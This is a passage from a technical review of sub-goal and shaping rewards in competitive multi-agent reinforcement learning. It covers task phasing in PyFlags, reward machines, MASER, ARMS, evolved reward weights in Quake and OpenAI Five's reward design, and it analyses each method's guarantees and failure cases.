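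### Tank capture the flag

PyFlags is a game in which two tanks try to steal each other's flags. Each tank can turn, drive forward and fire, and reappears at its own base 100 to 200 steps after being shot. The learner receives a reward of 1 for bringing the enemy's flag home and −1 when the opponent does the same. The opponent also fires at the learner, so random exploration is very unlikely to earn the positive reward.

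The opponent is the rule-based player that comes with the game, and Bajaj and colleagues used the same program as the demonstrator. The score is the difference between the numbers of flags the two tanks take, so an agent that matches the demonstrator averages zero. In temporal phasing, β rose by 0.1 whenever the average score over the last 50 episodes was at least zero. The researchers trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

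They compared task phasing with three other methods. The first combines HER, the hindsight relabelling method, with demonstrations. The second, Self-Adaptive Imitation Learning (SAIL), starts by imitating the demonstrator and adds the learner's own best attempts to the collection it imitates. The third, Random Network Distillation (RND), uses no demonstrations and rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, with unfamiliarity measured by how badly one network predicts another's output.

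Temporal phasing was the only method that beat the demonstrator, and it scored highest once the learner had full control. SAIL scored between temporal and reward phasing. RND learned nothing useful, which Bajaj and colleagues attribute to how much training exploration methods need.

The agent trained by reward phasing took the enemy's flag about five times per episode but could not outscore its opponent. Bajaj and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, in line with their warning that an agent might guard its own flag instead of attacking. But an agent that takes five flags without coming out ahead must be losing about as many, so its weakness seems to have been in defence, or in the balance between defence and attack, rather than in a failure to attack.

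The two versions of phasing also had different advantages. Temporal phasing used the rule-based program directly, so it did not have to learn an imitation policy, while reward phasing had to infer a reward from recordings. Temporal phasing raised β only once the agent was good enough. When Bajaj and colleagues raised the learner's share by 10 per cent every 1,000 episodes, temporal phasing did much worse, and it also depended on importance sampling. Reward phasing raised β by 0.05 every 200 episodes, so it finished after about 4,000 episodes. A schedule based on the agent's performance might have helped reward phasing too, but Bajaj and colleagues did not report testing one.

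HER with demonstrations learned a reasonable policy but did not beat the demonstrator. For this baseline, Bajaj and colleagues had to define a goal state, in which the tank is at its own base with the enemy's flag and the enemy does not have the tank's flag. They gave a weight of 1 each to holding the enemy's flag and keeping the tank's own flag safe, but only 0.1 to being at its base, to discourage the agent from simply staying there.

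This reward depends on how close the agent is to the goal, regardless of what the opponent is about to do. Two tanks equally close to the enemy's flag get the same reward, even if one is behind cover and the other is in the opponent's line of fire. The exposed tank is likely to get shot and lose its progress, but its reward does not fall until that happens. Bajaj and colleagues treat this as a drawback of HER in adversarial games. It may come more from the distance reward than from HER, since plain HER can reward the agent only for reaching a goal exactly. The experiment does not separate the effects of HER and the distance reward, nor does it test whether relabelling makes the agent overestimate its chances against an opponent.

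Temporal phasing's success is good evidence that an agent can learn from a mediocre player and then surpass it. It is weaker evidence about play against opponents in general, because the agent trained against one script, with help from a copy of that script, and was then tested against the same script. The agent may have learned general skills or found a weakness in the script that a human player would not share.

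### Two tasks for a robot arm

The other tests used a simulated robot arm and had no opponent. In one task, the arm had to pick up a block and carry it to a target. In the other, it had to push a block hard enough to slide to a target beyond the arm's reach and stop there. The true reward was 1 when the block was within 5 centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise.

Reward phasing did best here. In the main text, Bajaj and colleagues report that it outperformed the demonstrator in both tasks, though in one sentence of the appendix they name only the carrying task as a success. Near the end of training, they had to proceed very slowly to keep the agent from forgetting what it had learned by imitation. They cut α from 0.015 to 0.001 after three quarters of the phasing, so the last quarter took 250 increases in β, compared with 50 for the first three quarters.

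In the arm tasks, temporal phasing stalled when the learner had about half the control. If the learner dropped a block or pushed it out of reach, the demonstrator could not recover it and the attempt failed. In PyFlags, a tank that drove the wrong way could usually turn round, and a tank that was shot came back. SAIL also failed to match the demonstrator in the arm tasks, and Bajaj and colleagues suspect that unrecoverable mistakes were again the cause.

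A designer therefore has to judge in advance whether the learner can recover from its mistakes and whether the imitation reward is likely to trap it. Both problems could arise in many competitive games. In a strategy game, for example, a lost army is hard to replace, and many safe styles of play still lose. Neither version of phasing has an obvious advantage in such games.

Bajaj and colleagues hope to make the choice unnecessary by combining reward phasing with Dataset Aggregation, in which the demonstrator shows what action it would have taken in the positions the learner reaches. They expect the combined method to outperform temporal phasing in all their tasks, but it needs a demonstrator available throughout training.

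*SUN* (2026), a more recent paper on robots, also combines an imitated policy with a dense reward. It starts from a policy that imitates a controller, then refines it with rewards from a program that tracks progress through the task. Reinforcement learning without the imitated policy almost always failed, even with the program's rewards. Refining the imitated policy with a sparse reward left some tasks unsolved, and the program's rewards made success possible on all of those tasks. This supports using demonstrations and sub-goal rewards together, though these robots had no opponent either.

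### If the opponent also learns

The lemma and the theorem both apply against a fixed opponent. If the opponent learns, a policy's true return changes between rounds, so the returns that the theorem compares are no longer comparable.

Suppose the guard in the route example can move. With the guard on the direct route, the agent switches to the flank at β = 0.5 and its win rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, as the theorem predicts. The guard then follows it to the flank, and the agent's win rate falls to 10 per cent, lower than before phasing began. In the next round the agent goes back to the direct route and wins 80 per cent of its matches until the guard follows it again. The agent's true return rises and falls even though it finds the best policy in every round.

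The lemma fails for a similar reason. It requires that a small change in β change the optimal policy only slightly, but a learning opponent can greatly change the agent's best response while β stays the same. An entropy bonus makes the agent's policy react less sharply, but it does not limit how far the opponent's policy moves.

Temporal phasing also causes problems when the opponent is learning. At β = 0.5, half of the actions the opponent sees come from the demonstrator, so the opponent can do well by exploiting the demonstrator's habits. The learner then loses games because of actions it did not choose. By β = 1 the demonstrator is gone, and part of what the opponent learned is no longer useful. The opponent may then be poor practice for the learner, just when the learner's mistakes go uncorrected.

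The rule for raising β would also stop working in self-play, because two equal copies average a score of zero and would keep passing the PyFlags test by luck.

A designer can keep the guarantees by freezing the opponent while β goes from 0 to 1. If the other assumptions hold, this produces a best response to that opponent, and the designer can then repeat the process with a stronger one. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for training curricula, can vary the task and the choice of opponent at the same time. Its methods include drawing opponents at random from earlier copies of the agent, and favouring those that beat the current agent most often. The library would make such experiments easier to set up, but the proofs would still not apply if the mix of opponents changed during phasing.

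There is some evidence that a fixed script is a poor training opponent even when the agent will be tested against it. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared self-play in a card game with training only against a deterministic script called Smart. Self-play did better even in tests against Smart, which the researchers found counterintuitive. They suggest that the agent explored less because Smart kept leading games into the same kinds of position. In temporal phasing, the demonstrator also influences which positions the agent reaches, and in PyFlags it was the same script as the opponent, which could narrow the agent's experience further.

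A learning opponent might replace the phasing schedule. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), an attacker learns to set challenges for a team of defenders that is also learning, so the task becomes harder as the defenders improve. This approach needs no demonstrations or schedule for β, but the defenders still have to succeed occasionally at the start, which the demonstrator makes possible in task phasing. A demonstrator could help the defenders get their first wins, and a learning opponent could then make the game harder, but no published experiment appears to have tested this combination.

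## Sub-goals written as automata or found by the learner

Most of the sub-goal rewards described so far attach a number to an event, such as taking the flag, but many tasks also depend on the order of events. An agent that reaches its own base scores a capture only if it is carrying the enemy's flag, and if it dropped the flag on the way, it has to go back for it. A designer can write that order as a reward machine, or a learning algorithm can find the sub-goals or work out how much reward each should give.

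### A reward machine for capture the flag

A reward machine is a finite automaton, which means a short list of states with rules for moving between them. Each rule also has a reward. A machine for bringing home the enemy's flag could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | the agent takes the enemy's flag | Flag held | 0 |
| Flag held | a defender tags the agent | Flag lost | 0 |
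| Flag held | the agent reaches its own base | Home | 1 |
| Flag lost | the agent picks the flag up again | Flag held | 0 |
| Flag lost | a defender returns the flag | No flag | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns no reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Reward Machines in Stochastic Games* (Hu, Gaglione and colleagues, 2023) writes the next state as δ(v, l) and the reward as σ(v, l), where v is the machine's current state and l is the set of events that have just occurred. The designer must also supply a labelling function that identifies these events from the players' positions and actions.

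For example, an agent in a three-cell corridor must take the enemy's flag from the right cell and bring it back to its base in the left cell. There is no opponent yet, and the agent observes only its position. In the middle cell, it should go right if it still needs the flag and left if it has it, but it cannot tell these situations apart. If it always makes the same move there, it either never reaches the flag or never brings it home. Q-learning has only one value for each action in that cell, so it combines experience from the way out and the way back.

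If the agent also observes the machine's state, the middle cell becomes two states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the middle cell is worth 1 with the flag and 0.81 without it, and the agent can learn a separate action for each. The reward now depends only on the current combined state and the action, so ordinary Q-learning works again. In a two-player game, each player can have its own machine, and the combined state is (s, v₁, v₂).

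A machine can keep track of the order of sub-goals without rewarding any of them, as the one in the table does. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses automata this way. The designer writes each agent's goal as a formula in temporal logic, for example that an intruder eventually gets in and no collision ever happens. Software then turns the formula into an automaton. This can take an enormous amount of time in the worst case, but existing tools convert simple goals in milliseconds.

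An agent receives 1 at the end of the episode if it has met its goal and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of meeting the goal. Adalat and colleagues prove that adding the automata to the game preserves its payoffs and equilibria. The agents receive no sub-goal rewards that could mislead them, but their reward is still sparse.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.2 for taking the flag. If the designer also rewards picking up a dropped flag, the agent can take the flag, let a defender tag the agent, and pick the flag up again for another 0.2. Even without that second reward, the agent can wait for the defender to return the flag and then take it again. Both loops are easy to see in the table, so the designer can add up the rewards around each one before training begins. This is much harder for a bonus based on distance.

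*Reward Machines* (2020) also describes how to derive shaping rewards from the machine automatically. For example, if every transition took one step and always succeeded, "flag held" would be worth 1 and "no flag" 0.9. Using these values as potentials would leave the equilibria unchanged. But the values are the same whether or not a guard is waiting on the way home, so they may be a poor guide to the value of holding the flag.

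### Q-learning at an equilibrium

Hu and colleagues introduce their method, QRM-SG, with a game in which two agents on a grid try to capture each other. Each agent has a power base, and only the agent that visited its own base most recently can make a capture. The state of a reward machine records which agent that is, information that the agents' positions do not contain.

Each agent estimates the values of every pair of actions for both itself and its opponent. It then chooses and learns as follows:

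1. The estimates for the current combined state form a one-move game, called the stage game. The agent finds a Nash equilibrium of it with the Lemke–Howson method, a standard algorithm for two-player games.
2. The agent takes the most probable action in its equilibrium strategy. With probability 0.25 it takes a random action instead, in order to explore.
3. After both agents move, the events determine the rewards and the machines' next states.
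4. The agent finds an equilibrium of the next stage game and updates its estimates for both players.

For player j, the update is

qⱼ(s, v₁, v₂, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) qⱼ(s, v₁, v₂, a₁, a₂) + α[rⱼ + γ · Nashⱼ(s′, v₁′, v₂′)],

where α is the learning rate and Nashⱼ is player j's expected value at the equilibrium of the next stage game. Ordinary Q-learning would use the value of the agent's own best action there, but in a game that value depends on what the opponent does. To make these updates, each agent has to observe the other's actions, rewards and machine state.

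Hu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the values at a Nash equilibrium under three conditions. The agents must try every pair of actions in every combined state infinitely often, and the learning rate must fall in the usual way for Q-learning. Every stage game that arises during learning must also have a global optimum or a saddle point, which the agents use for the update. At a global optimum, each player gets its highest possible payoff in the stage game. At a saddle point, neither player gains by changing its own strategy, and neither is harmed if the other changes.

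Two-player zero-sum games always have a saddle point, although it may require random play. General-sum games may have neither a saddle point nor an outcome that is best for every agent. Suppose two teammates score only if they attack on the same side. On the left, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and on the right these rewards are swapped. No outcome is best for both, and at every equilibrium each can be harmed if the other changes its strategy. The designer cannot easily rule out such cases in advance, because the condition applies to the agents' changing estimates as well as to the final values.

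QRM-SG takes the most probable action in its equilibrium strategy, which is also a weakness in games that require random play. At the fork in the path home, the carrier's equilibrium strategy gives each path a probability of one half. If the agent always breaks this tie the same way, it takes the same path whenever it isn't exploring, and a defender could learn to block that path even if the estimated values are correct.

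Hu and colleagues tested QRM-SG on a 6 × 6 grid in which both agents learned. The opponent's task was always to reach its own base and then capture the main agent. The main agent had to disable the opponent's base before making a capture:

| Main agent's task | Opponent's start | Episodes for QRM-SG to reach equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| own base, opponent's base, capture | fixed | about 7,500 |
| own base, opponent's base, own base again, capture | fixed | about 1,000 |
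| own base, opponent's base, own base again, capture | one of two places | about 1,500 |

Two standard methods that observed only positions failed to reach the equilibrium in any of these tasks. When Hu and colleagues also gave one of them, Nash Q-learning, a list of which events had occurred, it reached the equilibrium in the simplest task after about 12,000 episodes but still failed in the other two. A likely reason is that the list has only one entry for the agent's own base, which is filled in on the first visit. After disabling the opponent's base, the agent therefore cannot tell whether it has returned to its own. The reward machine avoids this problem because it has a separate state for each stage.

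The experiments are therefore good evidence that recording the order helps. They are weaker evidence about strategy, because the researchers put the opponent so far from its base that it always fails at the equilibrium. The main agent ends with a reward of 1 and the opponent with 0. Neither needs to bluff or randomise, so the problem at the fork does not arise.

### Learning about several machine states from one step

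Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) is a single-agent method that uses each step to update the values for every state of the reward machine. Suppose the agent in the corridor walks from the middle cell to its base without the flag. It earns nothing, but under the machine's rules the same move would have earned 1 in the state "flag held". QRM updates the values for both states, so the agent learns about bringing a flag home even though it wasn't carrying one. The extra updates are called counterfactual because they concern machine states that the agent was not in.

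*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains why counterfactual updates are valid. The machine's state does not affect how the agent moves through the environment, so a move observed in one machine state is a fair sample for all of them. Hindsight relabelling copies only the goals the agent happened to reach, but a counterfactual update covers every machine state whatever the outcome, so it avoids the survivorship bias that made rushing the guard look safer than it was.

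But an opponent can break this condition. Suppose a guard ignores an agent without the flag but has a 50% chance of blocking an agent that carries it. An agent that walks home ten times without the flag succeeds every time. The counterfactual updates then count ten successful walks with the flag, although an agent actually carrying it would have succeeded about five times.

The problem goes away if the agent learns a value for each pair of actions. From the ten walks, the agent then learns only that the path is safe when the guard does not block it, which is true whether or not the agent has the flag. It still has to estimate how often the guard will block a carrier. QRM-SG learns values for pairs of actions, but its published algorithm makes no counterfactual updates and changes only the entry for the combined state the agents were actually in.

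*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents two algorithms, CROM and QROM, that combine counterfactual updates with opponent modelling (predicting what the other agents will do). Each agent knows its own reward machine but not the others'. This is more realistic than QRM-SG's assumption, since an opponent has no reason to reveal its objective.

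Opponent modelling can supply the missing estimate. If p(a₂) is the predicted probability of the opponent's action a₂, the agent can value its own action a₁ at

Σ p(a₂) · Q(s, v₁, a₁, a₂).

If a flag carrier expects the guard to block the left path 70 per cent of the time and the right path otherwise, it can estimate its probability of getting home as 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. The prediction needs to depend on whether the agent has the flag. Otherwise the prediction will average how the guard behaves towards carriers with how it behaves towards agents without the flag.

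An opponent can be harder to predict when the agent doesn't know the opponent's machine. For example, an opponent in midfield might always run towards the agent's base when it needs a flag and always run home when it has one. A model given only the opponent's position would predict each direction half the time, even though the direction depends entirely on whether the opponent has a flag. A model that uses the opponent's recent moves could do better. Opponents that learn are even harder to predict, since the guard in the earlier example can move to the right path once the carrier starts to favour it.

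Subramanian and colleagues prove convergence for versions of CROM and QROM that store a separate value for each state. They also report that the algorithms learned effective policies from less experience than existing methods in cooperative, competitive and mixed games. However, an agent that learns quickly can still be easy to exploit. Adalat and colleagues check for this more directly by fixing the agents' policies after training and searching for a change that would benefit one agent. If the search finds a large enough gain, the agents train once more. Because the search has a limited budget, it can miss a profitable change.

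### A badly chosen sub-goal stays badly chosen

A reward machine makes the task the designer wrote down easier to learn. In the route example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the flag and 1 for winning still favors the guarded direct route. With counterfactual updates, the agent may just learn to take the wrong route sooner.

An equilibrium of the shaped game can also be a bad outcome in the original game. In the earlier example, two teams with a bonus for touching the enemy's flag both earned the most by leaving their own flags undefended. That outcome is therefore a global optimum and satisfies the convergence condition for QRM-SG, so the theorem would support convergence to it.

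Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, study whether a designer with a limited budget can use a reward machine to pay players in a way that leads them to a better outcome for the designer. Payments can depend on what has happened so far, so the designer can reward a robot for visiting places in a particular order. Najib and Perelli consider the best and worst equilibria the players might reach separately, because a payment that creates a good equilibrium may leave a bad one in place. They prove that even deciding whether a suitable reward machine exists is computationally hard. A designer who adds sub-goal rewards by intuition may therefore have little idea which equilibria those rewards will produce.

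A learner can also construct the machine. In *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo, 2023), each member of a team learns a machine for its own part of the task. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues), the method starts with a machine for the whole task and learns how to divide it among the team. Both papers study cooperating agents, so they do not show whether a learner would find sub-goals that still work against an opponent.

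### Evolving the value of each event

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents learned how much to value events that the designers had already listed. Quake's default points may not be the best values for learning to win, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent in a population of 30 its own weights for the game's events. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise its own weighted total.

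The weights evolved according to which agents won. Agents played one another throughout training, and when one was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network and weights, with small random changes. A weight that made an agent chase the flag but lose the game was therefore likely to disappear.

The weighted events reward individual choices during a match, while selection needs only an estimate of how often each agent wins. Every agent may start out too weak to win except by luck, but when two of them play each other, one usually does better, so there is still something to select.

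The full agents reached an Elo rating of about 1,600, compared with about 1,300 for strong human players. Their lead over the self-play agent trained on Quake's own points does not isolate the effect of the evolved weights, because the full agents also had a wider range of opponents, evolved settings such as the learning rate, and a memory that worked at two speeds.

### Sub-goals for cooperating teams

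The Quake agents trained against opponents that were also learning. The other methods for finding sub-goals or shaping rewards have mostly been tested on easier problems, in which a team learns to cooperate against a scripted enemy or with no enemy.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *MASER*, look for sub-goals in a team's past battles. They use the small battles in StarCraft II that researchers often use to test cooperation, in which the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The team learns one value for the position as a whole, Q_tot, and one for each unit, Qᵢ. MASER takes a stored battle and, for each unit, finds the moment with the highest

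α · Qᵢ + (1 − α) · Q_tot/N,

where N is the number of units and α sets the balance between the unit and the team. What the unit observed at that moment becomes its sub-goal.

Suppose a marine's own value at three moments is 2, 6 and 4, and the team's value per unit is 3, 2 and 5. The marine's own value alone would make the second moment its sub-goal, perhaps because it was safely behind its teammates then. With α = 0.5, the scores are the averages of the two values, 2.5, 4 and 4.5, so MASER chooses the third moment.

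MASER then adds a penalty to the battle reward when the marine is far from its sub-goal. It measures distance by how similar the best actions are, so two observations are close if the same action is best in both, even if the marine is in a different place. The penalty is not potential-based, so the theorem about equilibria does not apply.

Jeon and colleagues report that MASER significantly outperformed other leading methods in battles with a sparse reward. The sub-goals come from the team's own estimates, so the designer does not need to know which positions are good. But if the team overestimates a risky position, MASER may send the marines there more often. A position that used to lead to victory could also remain a sub-goal after a learning enemy has found a way to counter it.

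Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, learn the shaping reward itself. Their method compares pairs of short stretches of play and trains a network to give more total reward to the one that earned more true reward. If the network gives two stretches totals of 0.3 and 0.1, it predicts that the first was better with probability

e^0.3/(e^0.3 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.55.

If the first was better, training widens the gap. The agents learn from the network's reward at every step instead of the sparse reward, and the algorithm alternates between improving the agents and improving the network.

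Abboud and Gal prove that when the game and the other players' policies are deterministic, an agent has the same best responses under any two rewards that rank all possible courses of play in the same order. Against an opponent that randomises, the sizes of the rewards also matter.

For example, suppose a loss is worth 0, a draw 0.4 and a win 1. An attack with equal chances of winning and losing is worth 0.5, more than a certain draw. If the learned reward for a draw is 0.8, the order is still loss, draw, win, but the agent should now play for the draw. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a carrier who faces a randomising guard at the fork.

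In the experiments, between 8 and 32 agents had to reach a series of destinations on a crowded grid without blocking one another, and there was no opposing team. Agents normally received 0.01 for each step along a suggested path, but Abboud and Gal held the rewards back and gave them together every 20 steps. Agents trained with ARMS generally received more reward than those trained with no shaping or with a distance-based potential, especially when there were many agents. The advantage grew when rewards came less often, and there was none when they came at every step.

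Some agents trained with ARMS also learned to step back and forth, collecting a small reward every other step, much like the vibrating soccer robot. Because the agents and the reward network learned from the same repetitive play, the network had few examples of better play. More exploration reduced the problem. Such a loop could be harder to escape if an opponent had also settled into a routine that left the agents alone.

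A potential function can be built from a vision model without learning from game outcomes. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The designer writes an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The program then draws the current state of a simulated football match as an image. CLIP scores how well the image fits the instruction, and the program uses that score as the potential.

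If the score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and γ is 0.99, the team earns 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.0475, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. The potential is zero at the end of each match, so the shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. A second, larger model uses replays and training records to pick an instruction from a prepared list for the next phase of training.

Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate than existing methods and play that looked more like human football. Their guarantee is more useful against opponents than MASER's reward because it prevents a formation that only looks like good attacking play from becoming worth more than winning. But CLIP's measure of a good attack comes from pictures and captions and does not reflect how this opponent defends. A poor instruction can still slow learning or lead the team to a worse equilibrium. A built-in program controls the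 other side in the environment's standard matches, so a higher win rate there does not show how the team would do against opponents that adapt.

### Does selection by win rate remove divergence?

Of these methods, only the evolved reward weights in Quake were selected directly for winning. Selecting for winning can correct some bad sub-goal rewards that self-play would leave in place, as with the two teams that leave their flags open because neither gains reward by going back to guarding.

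Now suppose a random change lowers one agent's weight for a touch from 0.1 to 0.07. Against a team with an open flag, the agent gets 0.4 + 3 × 0.07 = 0.61 for guarding and 8 × 0.07 = 0.56 for leaving its own flag open. It learns to guard, wins 70 per cent of its matches against the others, and its weights spread through the population. The others may earn more reward under their own weights, but that does not help them stay in the population.

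Selection works here because the population contains an opponent that can take advantage of the mistake. If the mistake costs nothing against the current population, it can persist. In the example of the two routes, suppose the agents in the population guard the direct route in half of their matches. An agent has to choose its route without knowing whether the guard is there, and it keeps learning if the opponents change:

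| Bonus for reaching the flag | Guard present half the time | Guard always present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | direct route, wins 50% | flank, wins 40% |
| 0.25 | direct route, wins 50% | flank, wins 40% |
| 1 | direct route, wins 50% | direct route, wins 20% |

All three agents win equally often when the guard is there half the time, so selection does not favour a smaller bonus. It may even favour the largest bonus, if the agent with that bonus finds the direct route sooner. When the agents later face a team that always guards the direct route, the first two switch to the flank, but the third keeps running into the guard.

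If the population learns to guard better, agents with the large bonus start to lose and selection removes them. But guarding also depends on evolved weights. If no agent gets much reward for guarding, strong guards may never appear, and the large bonus can survive until the agents meet someone from outside the population. The games testers who beat a fixed pair of DeepMind's agents were such outsiders. Their success shows that selection had left exploitable weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the reward weights caused them.

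Selection is also unreliable at removing small errors. In the route example, a bonus of 0.05 can lower an agent's win rate by at most 2 percentage points. Measuring one agent's win rate to within 2 points takes about 2,500 matches, so a slightly harmful weight can easily survive by chance.

Selecting weights by win rate therefore removes divergence only against the opponents used in the selection. A designer can add exploiters to that group, which would penalise a weight that sends the agent into an ambush if an exploiter discovers the ambush. The designer then needs different opponents for the final test, because the exploiters have helped to choose the weights.

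## Domains studied and what was measured in them

Selecting rewards by win rate corrects only the mistakes that the available opponents can punish. The same limit applies to experiments on sub-goal rewards, so it matters whom an agent trained against and whom it faced afterwards. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 team mentioned earlier. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, introduce a soccer simulator with a choice of two rewards. Wang, Das and Millard (2023), in *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*, add a third wrestler to simulated sumo. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compare rewards for agents that defend computer networks. Conditions vary widely across these and the earlier studies:

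| Domain and study | Sub-goals rewarded | Where they came from | Opponent in training | Opponent in testing | Win rate reported separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, marine robots (Kliem and Dasgupta) | closing in on the attacker, avoiding the edge, saving energy | designers | one or both of two scripts | the same two scripts | no, but game score |
| Capture the flag, Quake III (Jaderberg and colleagues) | taking, returning and capturing flags, tagging | the game's events, with evolved weights | a population of learning agents | agents and people | yes |
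| Capture the flag, PyFlags (Bajaj and colleagues) | acting like the demonstrator | demonstrations | a script | the same script | no, but difference in flags |
| Real-time strategy, Dota 2 (Berner and colleagues) | gold, experience, health, buildings | designers | current and earlier copies | agents and people | yes |
| Real-time strategy, StarCraft II (Vinyals and colleagues) | human build orders | recorded games | a league of agents | agents and people | yes, as a rating |
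| Real-time strategy, Generals.io (Straka and colleagues) | more land and troops than the opponent | designers | the current copy | agents trained with the other reward | yes |
| Team battles, StarCraft marines (Yang and colleagues) | damage dealt | designers | a script | the same script | yes |
| Soccer (Kurach and colleagues) | bringing the ball closer to goal | designers | a rule-based bot | the same bot | no, but goal difference |
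| Wrestling, sumo (Bansal and colleagues) | standing, staying near the centre | earlier work on walking | current and earlier copies | agents trained with the other reward | yes |
| Wrestling, TripleSumo (Wang and colleagues) | advancing, driving the opponent back | designers | one pre-trained wrestler | the same wrestler | yes |
| Racing, drones (Pasumarti and colleagues) | progress towards gates, or passing them | designers | none, or another learning drone | drones trained by other methods | yes |
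| Network defence (Bates and colleagues) | keeping each machine clean, avoiding costly actions | the simulators' usual rewards | a scripted attacker | the same attacker | no, but machines compromised |
| Robots with disturbances (Lee and Lee) | none | not applicable | an adversary that learns to push | forces of several sizes | no, only the agent's cost |

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight across a map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five takes some 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project, from what team members knew about the game, and made only small changes later. The main entries are:

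| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | the team |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | the hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | the hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |

The penalty for killing an enemy corrects for double counting, because the hero is also rewarded for the gold and experience a kill brings. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, the hero's net reward is 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6.

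The reward for destroying a barracks is larger than the reward for winning (6 versus 5), but only early in the game. Heroes become much stronger during a game, so late events would otherwise dominate the total reward. To prevent this, the researchers multiply every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, the reward for a barracks is 6 × 0.6³ = 1.3, while the reward for winning is still 5. The correction therefore also makes winning count for more, relative to the other rewards, as the game goes on.

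Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential functions and acknowledge that the guarantee for potential-based rewards does not apply. For example, a hero keeps its reward for gold even if it later loses the gold, whereas under a potential-based scheme it would lose the reward too.

Each hero's final reward is its own reward minus the enemies' average, which keeps the game zero-sum. If all ten heroes gather 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and has 0.6 subtracted, for a net reward of zero.

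A further setting, called team spirit, controls how much teammates share. With team spirit τ, a hero that earns ρ receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τ × (the team's average).

If one hero earns 5 and its teammates earn nothing, a τ of 0.5 gives that hero 3 and each teammate 0.5. In small-scale tests, a τ of 0 worked best at the start, probably because rewards were easier to link to each hero's own actions, but a τ of 0.5 soon did better. The researchers expected full sharing (a τ of 1) to be best later, since it matches the team's actual goal, but these tests covered only early training.

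The agents had started moving as a group of five, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. To discourage this, the researchers assigned heroes to particular areas and subtracted 0.15 from their reward for each second spent outside. They later trained agents with and without the assignments and found only a small difference, so the penalty turned out to be unnecessary.

Another agent, rewarded only for winning and losing, learned much more slowly than the one trained on the full list of rewards. It still reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. It played less well at the beginning of games but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

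This is a better result than DeepMind got from a similar reward in capture the flag, where the agent learned nothing. The discount factor may explain part of the difference. Berner and colleagues lengthened the agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour for this test. A win 45 minutes away is discounted to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its value with the shorter horizon, and to 47 per cent with the longer one. The test shows that an agent could learn to play competently without sub-goal rewards, but it doesn't show whether one could have beaten professionals without them.

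The full agent beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether anyone could find an exploitable weakness. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. This is unusually strong evidence that an agent trained on hand-written sub-goals can withstand unfamiliar opponents, although four days gave people little time to study it.

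### Marine robots

The defender in Kliem and Dasgupta's game guards its half of a 160 by 80 metre field and can tag an attacker from 10 metres away. Besides the points for tags and for losing the flag, the defender loses 2 points when the attacker gets the flag home and 2 when the defender leaves the field. The researchers multiplied all the game's points by 50 before adding their bonuses.

The designers used two learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. In the DQN version, the bonus for closing in rises from 0 at 30 metres to 0.25 at 20 metres and 1 at 10 metres. A defender that could hover 11 metres from the attacker would get 0.925 a step, for a discounted total of 92.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. An immediate tag earns a reward of 100, so the designers could increase the bonus only slightly before hovering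 became worth more than tagging, at least against an attacker that allowed it. In practice, when they tripled the slope of the bonus, the defender waited on the easy attacker's path and tagged it as it crossed the border.

Against the easy attacker, the DQN defender trained without shaping rewards performed best after 400,000 steps. The best performance came at 200,000 steps with the bonus for closing in, at 100,000 with the edge penalty, and at 50,000 with both. The defender trained with both made 11 tags at 50,000 steps and never let the attacker reach the flag. But its play was unstable, and the attacker took the flag four times at 100,000 steps and seven times at 150,000. Comparing only the best point of each run therefore makes shaping look more reliable than it was.

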